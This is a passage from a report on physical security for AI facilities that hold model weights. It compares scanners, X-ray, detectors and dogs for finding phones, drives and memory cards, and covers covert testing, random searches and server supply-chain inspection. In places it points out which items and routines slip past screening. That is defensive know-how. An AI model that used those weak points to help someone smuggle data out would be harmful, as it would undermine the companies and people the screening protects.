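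Scanners have improved since then, but it is hard to say by how much. In Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*, an official of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, says that new software halved the false alarm rate, but he does not give the rate. GAO (2014) recommended that the TSA collect data on secondary searches, which would have helped show how often scanners raise false alarms in practice. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

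False alarms may affect some people more than others. In 2022 GAO reported that officials at four airports and representatives of seven organisations, including the Sikh Coalition and the National Center for Transgender Equality, said that body scanners can send some passengers to further screening more often. An airline passenger may face this a few times a year, but an employee whose clothing or body regularly triggers the alarm would have a pat-down every working day, which is a good reason to offer another method.

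Millimetre-wave scanners don't expose people to X-rays, so a company can use them on staff every day. They can cost $250,000 or more, and people have to take everything out of their pockets, even tissues and paper. They make most sense at the door of the most restricted area, where few people pass and a metal detector alone would miss too much.

### X-raying people

A transmission X-ray scanner sends X-rays through the body to a detector on the other side. A beam of intensity I₀ that passes through material of thickness *x* comes out with intensity I₀e^(−μx), where μ describes how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. Metal has a much higher μ than plastic or flesh. The scanner can therefore show a phone or recorder under clothing, as well as objects inside the body, which millimetre-wave scanners can't detect.

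A small, thin object has a small *x*, so it changes the beam only slightly, and it may overlap bone or other dense tissue in the image. A sheet of paper absorbs almost none of the beam. Operators can also misread harmless objects. Images of implants or medical devices reveal private health information. More radiation generally gives a clearer image, so finding small objects conflicts with keeping the dose low.

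Backscatter scanners use X-rays that bounce off the person instead of passing through. They deliver less radiation but do not show objects inside the body. According to CJTTEC, the TSA removed them from US airports in 2012 because of concerns about anatomically accurate images.

The American standard for screening people with radiation, ANSI/HPS N43.17, limits the dose to 0.25 microsieverts per screening of a member of the public and 250 microsieverts per person per year at any one facility (Health Physics Society, 2024). A microsievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the likely harm to the body. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, also says that screening should benefit society overall and that people should be told about the exposure.

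According to NIST, the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1,000 microsieverts a year from all sources, and no more than 250 from a single venue if their other exposures are unknown. A general-use scanner may deliver up to 0.25 microsieverts per screening, a thousandth of the single-venue limit. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, therefore equate that annual limit with 1,000 screenings.

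A general-use scan delivers 0.25 microsieverts of radiation, about as much as a person receives from natural sources in an hour. An employee who works 230 days a year and is scanned on entry and exit has 460 scans and receives 115 microsieverts a year, less than half the annual limit. Leaving for lunch every day doubles this to 920 scans and 230 microsieverts, just below the limit. A technician who goes in and out five times a day would exceed it.

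The standard also has a category for limited-use scanners, which may deliver a higher dose per screening. A rule proposed by NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, would allow these scanners up to 10 microsieverts per screening but keep the annual limit at 250 microsieverts.

| Dose per scan | Scans allowed in a year | Working days at two scans a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 microsieverts | 1,000 | 500 (more than a full year) |
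| 2 microsieverts | 125 | 62 |
| 10 microsieverts | 25 | 12 |

At 2 microsieverts per scan, scanning an employee at every entry and exit would use up the annual allowance in about three months. A company could instead scan a random quarter of entries and exits, an average of 115 scans and 230 microsieverts per employee a year. About one employee in eight would still be selected more than 125 times by chance, which would exceed the allowance, so the system has to count each person's scans and stop at 125.

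A dose below the limit isn't enough to justify X-raying staff. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) applies three principles to security screening: the exposure must be justified, protection must be optimised, and doses must stay within limits. If a millimetre-wave scanner or a pat-down finds the same objects, any X-ray dose is hard to justify. Employees are also less free to refuse than air passengers.

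The rules vary by country. The Government of Canada's *Whole body X-ray transmission security scanner radiation protection guidance* largely follows the American standard. iTeh Standards' *Radiation protection instrumentation* describes the second edition of the international standard, which replaces one from 2010 and covers the safety of people being screened, operators and anyone nearby. Some places restrict non-medical X-rays of people, so a company should check local law before it buys a scanner.

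For most AI facilities, transmission X-ray is suited to rare secondary searches, if they use it at all. Prisons have a stronger case for using it because they search for drugs and weapons inside the body, and because most prisoners do not go through the gate twice a day.

### Baggage X-ray and CT

X-raying a bag doesn't raise these questions about dose, as long as the machine's shielding works and people keep their hands out. An ordinary baggage scanner produces a flat image. It often uses two X-ray energies, and software compares the results to estimate whether an item is mostly organic material, such as food or paper, or mostly metal, and colours the image accordingly. The operator then has to recognise the objects.

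Objects overlap in a flat X-ray image, so a laptop, its charger and a bundle of cables can be hard to tell apart. Computed tomography (CT) reduces this problem by taking measurements from many directions. Each measurement gives the total X-ray absorption along one line through the bag, and software uses these totals to calculate how much each small block of space absorbed. The operator can rotate the three-dimensional image or view it one slice at a time.

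Small objects are still hard to find. Suppose, for illustration, that each block is a cube one millimetre across. A bag measuring 50 by 35 by 20 centimetres contains 35 million blocks, a portable drive perhaps 70,000 and a microSD card about 165. The card is in the data, but a person or software has to detect it. Airport software is designed to detect explosives and weapons, so a manufacturer may have to retrain it on drives and cards before it is much help to an AI company.

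X-ray and CT images also don't show whether an item is authorized to enter or leave, so guards still have to compare serial numbers with the written release. Paper, particularly a thick stack, shows up as a shape, but the operator can't read a page or know whether it is confidential.

A facility can cheaply improve screening by limiting what people bring. If staff carry lunch in a clear bag and leave everything else in a locker, the image has little clutter and the guard can inspect anything unexpected by hand. A small site with that rule may not need CT. At a research office where everyone has a backpack, CT would save many bag searches, but only if the operators have practised with images of data carriers.

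### Non-linear junction detectors

A non-linear junction detector looks for electronics by sending out a radio signal at one frequency and checking for harmonics, which are signals at exact multiples of that frequency. Most ordinary objects reflect only the original frequency. A semiconductor junction, the part of a chip or diode where two differently treated materials meet, distorts the signal and sends back harmonics, even when the device is switched off.

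The method is attractive to an AI facility because nearly every modern recorder and digital storage device contains semiconductors. It can't detect paper or optical discs, and rusty or loosely touching pieces of metal can also produce harmonics. Nor can it distinguish a forbidden chip from an authorised one. Staff badges, car keys, hearing aids and laptops all contain semiconductors, so even a perfect detector would alarm on many people who aren't smuggling anything.

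In the Pennsylvania trial, the detector found 94% of the phones, whether they were on or off. It gave false alarms on 33% of authorised electronics and 28% of other objects. The guard had to hold it within about seven inches (18 centimetres) of a phone, and finding a phone in a cell took up to seven minutes on average.

At these rates, a silent check is better evidence that a bag has no phone than an alarm is that it has one. Suppose that one bag in 100 contains a forbidden phone and that the trial's rates carry over to bags. An alarm then raises the chance that a bag contains a phone from 1% to only about 3%, while a silent check lowers it to roughly 0.1%. The trial did not include memory cards, which have far less circuitry to return a signal, so this result applies only to phones.

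The trial also included two radio-frequency detectors, which pick up a phone's own transmissions. During an active call they found every phone at up to 125 feet (38 metres), with no false alarms. They could not detect a phone that was off. A phone on standby contacted the network only briefly, so officers often knew one was nearby but could rarely locate it. These detectors also cannot find a recorder that has no radio. They are useful for enforcing a phone ban inside a building, as a supplement to the search at the door.

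After the formal tests, officers kept all four devices for 60 days and preferred the radio detectors. They were frustrated by the false alarms from the other two and thought a thorough hand search would find a phone just as quickly. Their view matters because guards tend not to use a detector they distrust. At an AI facility, a non-linear junction detector is suited to sweeps of empty rooms and to secondary searches of bags and toolboxes after the owner has taken out all declared electronics.

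### Dogs that find storage media

Trainers can teach dogs to recognise the smell of electronics, so detection doesn't depend on a device's metal content, density or radio signals. *Cell Phone Detection Canines for Contraband Interdiction in Correctional Settings* (Shaffer, Russo and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with staff who run dog programmes at ten US state prison agencies. Several agencies train dogs to find hard drives, thumb drives and microSD cards as well as phones. By one estimate, as many as 80% of states use dogs to look for phones in prisons.

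Shaffer and colleagues say the smell that dogs are trained to find comes from two chemicals on circuit boards and removable media, and that many people wrongly attribute it to lithium batteries. Their source for the chemistry is an article on a technology news site, and they acknowledge that misinformation about the scent is common among trainers. Some trainers use pieces of smashed old phones, while others use whole phones. Dogs may still learn the task, but a buyer cannot assume that two dogs have learned to find the same thing.

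The smell also remains after the object is gone. Shaffer and colleagues report that a dog is likely to respond to an empty pocket if the person carried a phone in it before arriving. At an AI facility, almost everyone in the entry queue would have done so. Technicians who had handled drives all day would leave with the smell on their hands and clothes. In both cases, the dog would correctly detect the smell, but its response would give the guard no reason to suspect the person.

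Prisons had a similar problem when they began giving prisoners tablets. Massachusetts, Minnesota and North Carolina reported more unnecessary alerts and now have prisoners put their authorised devices in plain view before a search. Florida found its phone dogs ineffective after tablets were introduced and ended the programme. An AI facility contains far more authorised electronics than a prison does.

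When Shaffer and colleagues wrote their report, nobody had properly evaluated how well these programmes work, and they recommended that researchers do so. Most agencies count the phones their dog teams recover, but a dog's alert leads to a more thorough hand search, so it is often unclear whether the dog or the search found the phone. *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs*, a 2026 review, lists electronic devices among the targets of detection dogs and concludes that the dogs' effectiveness depends largely on training and motivation. It also reports that dogs often match or exceed the sensitivity of instruments, but that finding covers detection dogs in general and does not give a detection rate for memory cards.

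The agencies put the annual cost of one dog and handler at between $62,000 and $261,834, mostly depending on local pay and benefits. A dog also needs rest and constant practice, and some employees will be allergic to it or afraid of it. Searching staff every day would waste most of the dog's ability. It could be worth hiring a dog and handler to check parcels, or the belongings of a small group who have not handled electronics recently, if the company first tests the team with hidden cards and clean bags.

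### Matching the methods to the list

Layers of screening help most when they fail for different reasons. A metal detector therefore works better alongside a millimetre-wave scanner, which also responds to shape, than alongside a second metal detector. For bags, a non-linear junction detector can confirm that an unclear object in an X-ray image contains electronics.

A sensible arrangement for a Red Zone is a walk-through metal detector for everyone, X-ray for the few bags allowed in, and hand-held and junction detectors for secondary searches. A company that needs to find memory cards on people could add a millimetre-wave scanner, but only after its own trials show that the scanner detects them often enough to be useful.

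Performance can also decline after installation. GAO reported that the US Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners in 2015 and 2016 and found that some no longer met their detection requirements. These machines are of little use for finding data carriers, but other detectors can also drift or break. Guards should therefore repeat the acceptance tests at regular intervals, using the same phone, drive, recorder and card.

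The ratings below are judgements based on the physics and the trials above. None is a measured rate for an AI facility.

| Method | Phones, laptops and drives | Small recorders | Memory cards | Paper | Daily use on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through metal detector | Good | Fair; depends on metal content | Poor at ordinary settings | None | Good |
| Hand-held metal detector | Good | Good at close range | Uncertain; needs testing | None | Secondary search only |
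| Ferromagnetic detector | Good for phones and hard disks, weaker for solid-state drives | Depends on magnets or steel | Poor | None | Good, away from other steel |
| Millimetre-wave scanner | Good | Fair | Uncertain; needs testing | Thick stacks only | Good if false alarms are low |
| Transmission X-ray | Good | Good | Uncertain; needs testing | Poor | Limited by dose |
| Baggage X-ray or CT | Good | Good if the operator recognises them | Uncertain; CT is better | Visible but not readable | Good, for bags only |
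| Non-linear junction detector | Good at close range | Good at close range | Uncertain; needs testing | None | Secondary search only |
| Trained dog | Probably good, with many needless alerts | Probably good | Possible; no measured rate | None | Poor |

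## Measuring how often screening fails

Physics can help predict which objects a detector will respond to, but not how often guards will catch a phone during the morning rush. That rate can't be calculated from a log of confiscated items either, because the log leaves out everything the guards missed. Guards at US federal buildings found more than 750,000 prohibited items in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). In covert tests over the same four years, they missed the test item about half the time.

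A covert test is an authorised attempt to carry a test item through a checkpoint without telling its staff. The tester knows the item is there, so each attempt is a definite detection or miss. The share of attempts detected is an estimate of the detection probability.

### Covert tests at American checkpoints

In the best-known tests, in 2015, undercover teams from the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security got prohibited items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. ABC News first reported the figure and officials confirmed it to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The Secretary of Homeland Security did not confirm it, because the results were classified, but he reassigned the acting head of the TSA and ordered retraining (GBH, 2015).

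Three detections in 70 attempts is a detection rate of about 4%. If the attempts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 1% to 12%. But the teams did not represent typical smugglers. Good Morning America reported that John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, told lawmakers that testers know the agency's procedures exactly and can prepare items better than the best terrorists could. The TSA (2008) had made a similar point, describing its covert tests as a way to find weaknesses and "not a test of how good our officers are".

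The inspector general, John Roth, blamed a combination of technology, procedures and human error, and said his teams had tested at eight airports (The Washington Times, 2015). He later told the Senate that the tests evaluated both the software that interprets body scans and the officers who respond to its alarms (Roth, 2016). The head of the TSA told Congress that retraining officers would not be enough. The blog emptywheel quoted this testimony, and its author concluded that the agency had put speed ahead of security. A facility that has to admit 300 people in half an hour will face the same pressure to put speed first.

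The TSA's own internal tests had shown similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Roth (2015) testified that checked baggage screening had not improved since 2009, despite an investment of more than $550 million.

The inspector general's teams tested checkpoints again in 2017. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reports weaknesses in both the equipment and the officers' performance but gives no failure rate. Fortune (2017) reports that a source told ABC News the rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%. Outsiders can't tell whether the drop from 96% to about 80% reflects better screening, because they don't know how many tests the teams ran in 2017 or whether the items were as hard to find as before.

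The inspector general's office issued a newer report on airport checkpoints in November 2025, and its results are classified too. GAO has published counts for other government buildings.

| Tests | Attempts | Items found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airports, 2015 (press figure) | 70 | 3 | 4% |
| Federal buildings, internal tests reported in 2010 | 53 | 18 | 34% |
| Federal buildings, GAO's tests reported in 2025 | 27 | 14 | 52% |
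| Veterans' medical facilities, GAO's tests reported in 2026 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

GAO's investigators entered the federal buildings with a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife in a bag. With only 27 attempts, the true rate for such tests could plausibly be from about 32% to 71%. GAO also warns that it did not choose a representative sample of federal buildings.

The zero at the veterans' facilities mostly reflects a lack of screening. Only two of the 30 sites had metal detectors, according to GAO's *Facility Security* (2026). One was not in use. The other sounded an alarm, but the officers did not respond, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026). The unanswered alarm is more instructive for an AI facility, because a purchasing manager would count that detector as working.

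### What a small site can learn from them

None of these percentages applies to an AI facility. Airport officers look for weapons and explosives on strangers, while guards at an AI facility look for phones, drives and memory cards on a few hundred people they see every day. Familiarity could help, because a guard may notice that someone is nervous or has brought an unusual bag. It could also lead the guard to trust a colleague's explanation for an alarm.

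Pistole's objection is weaker at an AI facility. Few airline passengers have studied the TSA's procedures, so a tester who knows them may be harder to catch than a typical smuggler. But an employee who goes through the same door twice a day knows the procedure almost as well as the guards do, so a tester with that knowledge realistically represents an insider.

Measured detection rates can depend heavily on who runs the tests. The TSA had local airport staff and visiting headquarters teams run the same scenarios, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared their results for about 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 in the first half of 2018. The two groups' detection rates were acceptably close for checked baggage. At the passenger checkpoints, the local testers reported higher rates, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit for trustworthy results.

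GAO's observers found some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. An officer at another said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams assembled their own test items, so some items may have been easier to find than others.

An AI company that lets its guard supervisor run the tests should therefore expect flattering results. But it can't copy the TSA's rule against recruiting testers from the airport they will test, because a stranger has no badge and never reaches the search. The company can instead ask employees from different departments to carry one item each, directed by someone outside the guard force.

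### Why guards miss rare items

Guards spend almost all their time searching people who carry nothing prohibited. Searchers tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of searches in which a target is present.

*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) measured how often people miss rare targets, using a task loosely based on baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools among semi-transparent pictures of other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but at the lowest prevalence people tended to give up in less time than they typically needed to find one.

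People also become more reluctant to report a target when they rarely see one. Signal detection theory separates this reluctance from their ability to distinguish targets from harmless objects. It measures that ability as *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the detection probability, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts each probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

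Suppose that a guard's *d*′ is 2. If the guard readily calls for a closer look, the detection probability might be 93% and the false alarm rate 30%. A more reluctant guard with the same *d*′ might detect 70% and flag only 7% of harmless bags. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that when targets were rare, searchers mainly became more reluctant to report them, while their ability to distinguish targets from harmless items stayed intact. Telling guards to "look harder" may therefore do little unless the company also accepts more false alarms.

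Some of the misses may be slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people could correct their previous answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. They had got used to pressing the "nothing there" button and noticed their mistake a moment too late. But *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) showed that letting people correct their answers didn't solve the problem when the images were more complicated. An X-ray of a backpack is more like those images, so a button to recall the last bag is useful but not enough.

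Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied much rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of searches from the mobile game Airport Scanner. Players found 92% of the prohibited items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. The players were members of the public with nothing at stake and had less practice with the rarest items, so a trained guard could do considerably better.

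Real carriers at an AI facility would be rarer still. With 2,000 crossings a day, 250 working days a year and one carrier a year, the prevalence is one in 500,000 crossings, about 750 times lower than 0.15%. Nobody can run an ordinary experiment at that rate, because each participant would have to search for years to see a single target.

All these experiments used images, so they apply most directly to the operator of a baggage X-ray. A walk-through metal detector works automatically, but the guard who responds to its alarms may still lose interest.

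### Practice with targets that turn up

Training alone doesn't remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, tested 125 new TSA officers during their final evaluation. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks and the last, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat and the officers got immediate feedback.

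The officers found a larger share of threats in the fourth block, which confirmed that the effect applies to trained people. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three. A short burst of frequent targets with feedback seems to make people more willing to report a rare one afterwards, although the experiment didn't show how long this lasts.

An AI facility could easily try the same thing. At the start of a shift, a supervisor would give each guard 20 practice bags, half of which contain a drive, a recorder or a memory card, and then show the guards what they missed. At 30 seconds a bag, this would take ten minutes. Covert tests later in the shift would show whether the practice is worth the time.

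Many airport X-ray machines give operators practice during normal work through threat image projection. The software occasionally inserts an artificial image of a prohibited item into the scan of a real bag, then shows the operator whether they found it. Operators see more targets this way and get feedback that they would almost never get from real smuggling.

Inserted images also produce far more data than covert tests. If a site X-rays 200 bags a day and inserts an image into 2% of them, it gets about 1,000 results a year. Split among ten operators, that is about 100 results each, which is enough to estimate each operator's detection rate to within about ten percentage points.

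Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling results over time before judging anyone, and using a large library of images that represent the items operators need to find. An AI facility that used an airport's library of guns and bombs would measure the wrong skill. Operators may also learn to recognise the inserted images. The method doesn't test pat-downs, bag searches or what happens after an operator calls for help, so a site still needs to test those with real objects.

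### One carrier among half a million crossings

Suppose 2,000 people cross the checkpoint each day, one carrier comes through each year, and the false alarm rate is 5%. Almost every crossing is innocent, so guards handle about 100 false alarms a day. If each secondary search takes three minutes, these alarms take up five staff-hours a day, or ten if each search needs two officers.

The checkpoint produces 25,000 false alarms over 250 working days. If the detector has an 80% chance of responding to the one thief who passes through in that time, any given alarm has about a one in 31,000 chance of being real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce false alarms to 20 a day, but still only about one alarm in 6,000 would be real.

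Guards have to follow up every alarm, because a checkpoint whose guards ignore alarms has a detection probability of zero, however good the detector is. Covert tests give guards a reason to keep checking, since guards who know about the tests can expect to find something occasionally. With one test a week and one thief a year, about 50 of every 51 prohibited items carried deliberately past the guards belong to a tester. Guards must still treat each find as real until the tester produces a letter of authorisation that someone else can confirm.

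### Searching one person in ten

A site that can't search everyone closely may select people at random. If guards search 10% of people and find half of the prohibited items those people carry, they catch 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, of trips on which someone carries a prohibited item. Someone who makes 20 such trips has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting through every time, so the guards catch about 64% of people who make 20 trips.

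That 64% assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the item. Suppose instead that half the carriers use an object that guards always find when they search, and the other half use one they never find. The average detection probability is still 50%, and guards still catch carriers on 5% of single trips. But over 20 trips they catch about 88% of the first group and nobody in the second, however many times they search them, so they catch 44% overall.

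If a facility searches 10% of people and a search finds a carried item half the time, it catches 5% of single trips. Searching 20% of people would raise that to 10%, as would finding every item carried by the original 10%. Searching everyone would catch 50%. A company that fears a single theft of model weights therefore needs to search everyone at that boundary and make each search more likely to find what a person is carrying.

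The selection has to be random. If guards stop every tenth person, anyone in the queue can work out who will be stopped by counting. If guards choose for themselves, they will tend to spare their friends and senior managers, or stop people who look unfamiliar, which is unfair and predictable. A computer can select people as they present their badges, with the same probability each time and no way for a guard to cancel the selection.

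The records should then show about 40 searches for a person who crosses 400 times in a year at a 10% selection rate. A count of 30 or 50 is within normal variation, but fewer than 20 would be very unlikely by chance. A supervisor who sees a count that low should find out whether somebody has been skipping the searches.

### When two checks miss the same things

Suppose one check misses 30% of prohibited items and another misses 40%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 12% (0.30 × 0.40). If the second check misses everything the first one misses, together they still miss 30%. An operator who knows only the two individual rates can't tell which figure is closer to the actual combined rate.

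Independence often fails because some objects are harder to find by any method. In this invented example, half the test items are phones and half are memory cards.

| | First check misses | Second check misses | Both miss, if independent for each object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Memory cards | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 18% |

The average miss rates are still 30% and 40%, and the checks are independent for each kind of object, but together they miss 18% of the items. An operator who multiplied the averages would have reported 12%. A thief who chooses a memory card gets through 35% of the time, about three times the reported rate.

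People can also make checks depend on each other. The second guard may search less carefully because the first has cleared the bag, or both may be tired at the end of a night shift. To measure how the checks perform together, testers need to carry the same object through the whole sequence. They also need to test the second check separately, because an item caught at the first never reaches it.

### How many tests are enough

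A few successful tests are weak evidence that screening is reliable. If guards detect the item in all ten tests, their true detection probability could still be as low as 74%, because a checkpoint that finds 74% of items has about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. In general, *n* tests without a miss support the claim that the detection probability is at least *p*, with 95% confidence, if *p*ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

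| Detection probability to demonstrate | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to set the number of tests in advance. If it keeps testing until the result looks good, or excludes a miss because the guard was new, the table no longer applies. Before testing, TSA inspectors write down which results they will exclude, according to GAO.

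One test a week gives about 50 results a year. Splitting them among a phone, a portable drive, a recorder and a memory card leaves 12 or 13 for each item. Even if guards find an item in all 13 tests, the result only supports a claim that they detect it at least about 79% of the time. TSA inspectors ran 280 tests of one scenario at larger airports, enough to estimate a detection rate to within about six percentage points. A small site could not run that many tests on a single item without its guards noticing.

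A small site can get more from its tests by testing the detector and the guards separately. A detector responds the same way whether or not the test is secret, so a technician can openly walk through it 300 times with the same drive in under two hours. These open passes should involve several people of different builds in ordinary work clothes. The site can then use its covert tests to measure what guards do after an alarm. If the detector responds to 95% of passes and guards find the drive after 80% of those alarms, the checkpoint finds the drive 76% of the time.

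The number of guards also limits how many tests a site can run. The TSA's inspectors exclude a result if the officer has already been tested with the same item. Under that rule, a site with 12 guards and four test items can collect at most 48 usable results before it needs new items or new guards. If the site counts repeat tests, it should report them separately, because they partly measure whether the guard remembers the earlier test.

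GAO describes other precautions that the TSA's inspectors take. They tell the airport's security director about the tests only just before they begin. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because officers warn one another. Testers have a prepared story about their journey and don't return to the same airport for a set period. At a site with one door, every guard will hear about a test within hours, so one test per shift is about the maximum.

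What to test matters as much as when to test. GAO found that the TSA's other testing office relied mainly on professional judgement to choose its tests and rarely tested the lane for pre-approved, low-risk travellers. Only one of its 30 scenarios in fiscal year 2017 involved that lane, although the agency's risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios involving it. At an AI company, the equivalent groups are executives, guards coming off duty and technicians with approved toolboxes. If the tests cover only ordinary employees with backpacks, they don't measure how often screening fails for the people whom guards find hardest to challenge.

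Outside researchers have defeated a body scanner in a laboratory, so a manufacturer's certificate can't replace tests by people trying to get past the machine. The company should share the details of such tests and its detection rates only with the few people who need them.

Testers at an AI facility should carry blank devices, never real data, and tell the guards as soon as they are caught. The company has to count every test item back in. It also needs to test with harmless items to learn the false alarm rate.

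### Deterrence and routine

Even a 5% chance of being caught may deter an employee with a career to lose, but deterrence is hard to measure. If searches find nothing for a year, it may be because nobody wanted to try, because people were too afraid to try, or because the guards missed everyone who did. Covert tests can show whether the last explanation is plausible, but they can't distinguish between the first two. A company should therefore not assign deterrence a percentage and count it as an extra layer of security.

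Employees learn how good the searches are by going through them. Someone who crosses a checkpoint 460 times a year, with a 10% chance of selection each time, is closely searched about 46 times. By the end of the year they know how long a search takes, what guards tend to examine and which guards are in a hurry. Tests that use only people new to the search may overstate the probability of catching such an employee, so some testers should be long-serving employees.

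Unpredictable screening makes this knowledge less useful. The computer should select people at the same rate at night, at weekends and during the morning rush, and guards should sometimes change which belongings they examine most closely. If close searches stop whenever the queue gets long, employees will notice within weeks. Officers from another site can occasionally take over the lane without warning, which also disrupts any understanding between a guard and a regular visitor.

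Tests need a random schedule. The TSA's guidance tells local coordinators to vary the time of day and the day of the month so that officers don't expect a test. A coordinator who picks dates by hand will probably avoid Sunday nights. Drawing dates at random from a list of every shift in the year prevents this. The draw should allow two tests in the same week, or guards will relax after each one.

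### Acting on a miss

A failed test is useful only if the company finds out which step failed. GAO reviewed 488 usable internal tests at federal buildings and found that the agency had entered "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80% of them. The written accounts sometimes pointed to a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a guard's poor secondary search. TSA testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the task seriously. GAO watched some of them choose one of the three by ruling out the other two.

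A better form would record whether the detector responded, whether the guard noticed, whether a secondary search took place, and whether the guard found the item and recognised it as prohibited. A detector that didn't respond needs adjustment or replacement. A guard who found a memory card and handed it back needs a clearer list of prohibited items rather than more practice with X-ray images.

After a test finds a fault, someone with a budget has to fix it. Between 2015 and September 2018, the TSA's inspectors submitted nine weaknesses to a central process for fixing them. None had been formally resolved by the end of that period, and in some cases the agency took up to seven months to assign an office to start the work. The Department of Homeland Security later added deadlines for the main steps, according to GAO (2019).

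Secrecy can prevent repairs. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding of the 2025 airport tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. In March 2026, the inspector general was still waiting for the agency's formal response. An AI company has good reason to hide its miss rates from most employees, but the head of the guard force and the executive who pays for the equipment need to see them. They should agree on a date for the repair, and after that date a tester should try to carry the same item through the door again.

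## Inspecting deliveries, servers and rooms

Searches at the door cover only what people carry. A server delivered to the loading bay contains thousands of legitimate electronic parts, and a guard has no practical way to spot an extra one. Someone allowed to use a meeting room can leave a device there, and searching that person on the way out won't find it. A facility therefore has to inspect its equipment and rooms as well as its people.

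### Suppliers and transport

Inspecting a server starts with paperwork. Thiergart and colleagues want the company to keep an inventory of its suppliers, rate how critical each one is, and write contracts that pass its security requirements on to subcontractors. The checks extend to companies four or five steps up the supply chain. Such records can reveal that a drive came from an unfamiliar reseller or that a manufacturer has moved production to another factory, both of which NIST's commentary treats as reasons to inspect a product. But they can't show what an employee at an approved factory did to the product.

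At SL5, RAND would limit a company to hardware that it develops itself or that a highly reliable source recommends, such as a national security agency with a short list of trusted providers. This may work for cables and switches, but only a few companies make accelerators for frontier models.

A company can avoid relying on a single supplier for some equipment. Thiergart and colleagues put two network encryptors from different manufacturers in series on each link between sites, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. This does not work for accelerators, because each chip has to compute on unencrypted weights.

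Someone can also tamper with equipment between the factory and the customer. In a 2010 internal document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on.

Sealed transport makes it harder to tamper with servers during delivery. The manufacturer closes each crate with a numbered seal and sends the seal numbers and photographs to the customer separately, so somebody who intercepts the crate cannot also change the record. An intact seal is evidence only about the journey, because a factory worker could have tampered with the server before anyone sealed the crate.

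The company can also choose at random which servers will hold the weights, so that a single modified server is less likely to be used. If it buys 1,000 identical servers and draws lots after delivery to choose 100, a server modified in transit has a 10% chance of being chosen. The draw doesn't help if the attacker has modified all 1,000, but inspectors are much more likely to discover tampering on that scale.

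### Weighing, X-rays and trusted samples

Weighing is quick and finds large changes. A server with eight accelerators can weigh more than 100 kilograms. If otherwise identical servers differ by 50 grams (an invented figure), weighing will reveal a missing accelerator but not an extra ten-gram circuit board. Weighing small components separately makes such additions easier to detect, since ten grams is a tenth of the weight of a 100-gram drive.

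X-rays show the inside of a case without anyone having to open it. Thiergart and colleagues list X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing among the ways to examine critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards. Large metal heat sinks and stacked circuit boards can obscure parts of the image. An X-ray can show that a component is present but not what software it contains.

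In 1984 the NSA replaced electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and took the old equipment back to the United States for examination. X-rays revealed implants in typewriters that earlier inspections had missed. The agency eventually found 16 implants, which had been transmitting what staff typed, in some cases since the 1970s.

To recognise an unexpected part, inspectors need a reference, which they can make by taking a sample server apart and photographing every board. If the factory added the same part to every server, the sample will contain it too, and inspectors will see no difference. Manufacturers also substitute connectors and other small parts when a supplier runs out, so inspectors will find many harmless differences. They may have to ask the manufacturer to explain a difference, even though the manufacturer could have tampered with the server.

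How many servers to inspect depends on how widespread the tampering is likely to be. If one server in a delivery of 1,000 contains an implant, a random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. If 50 servers contain implants, a sample of that size has a better than 90% chance of including at least one. Sampling is therefore reasonable for faults that affect many units, but every server that will hold model weights needs to be inspected.

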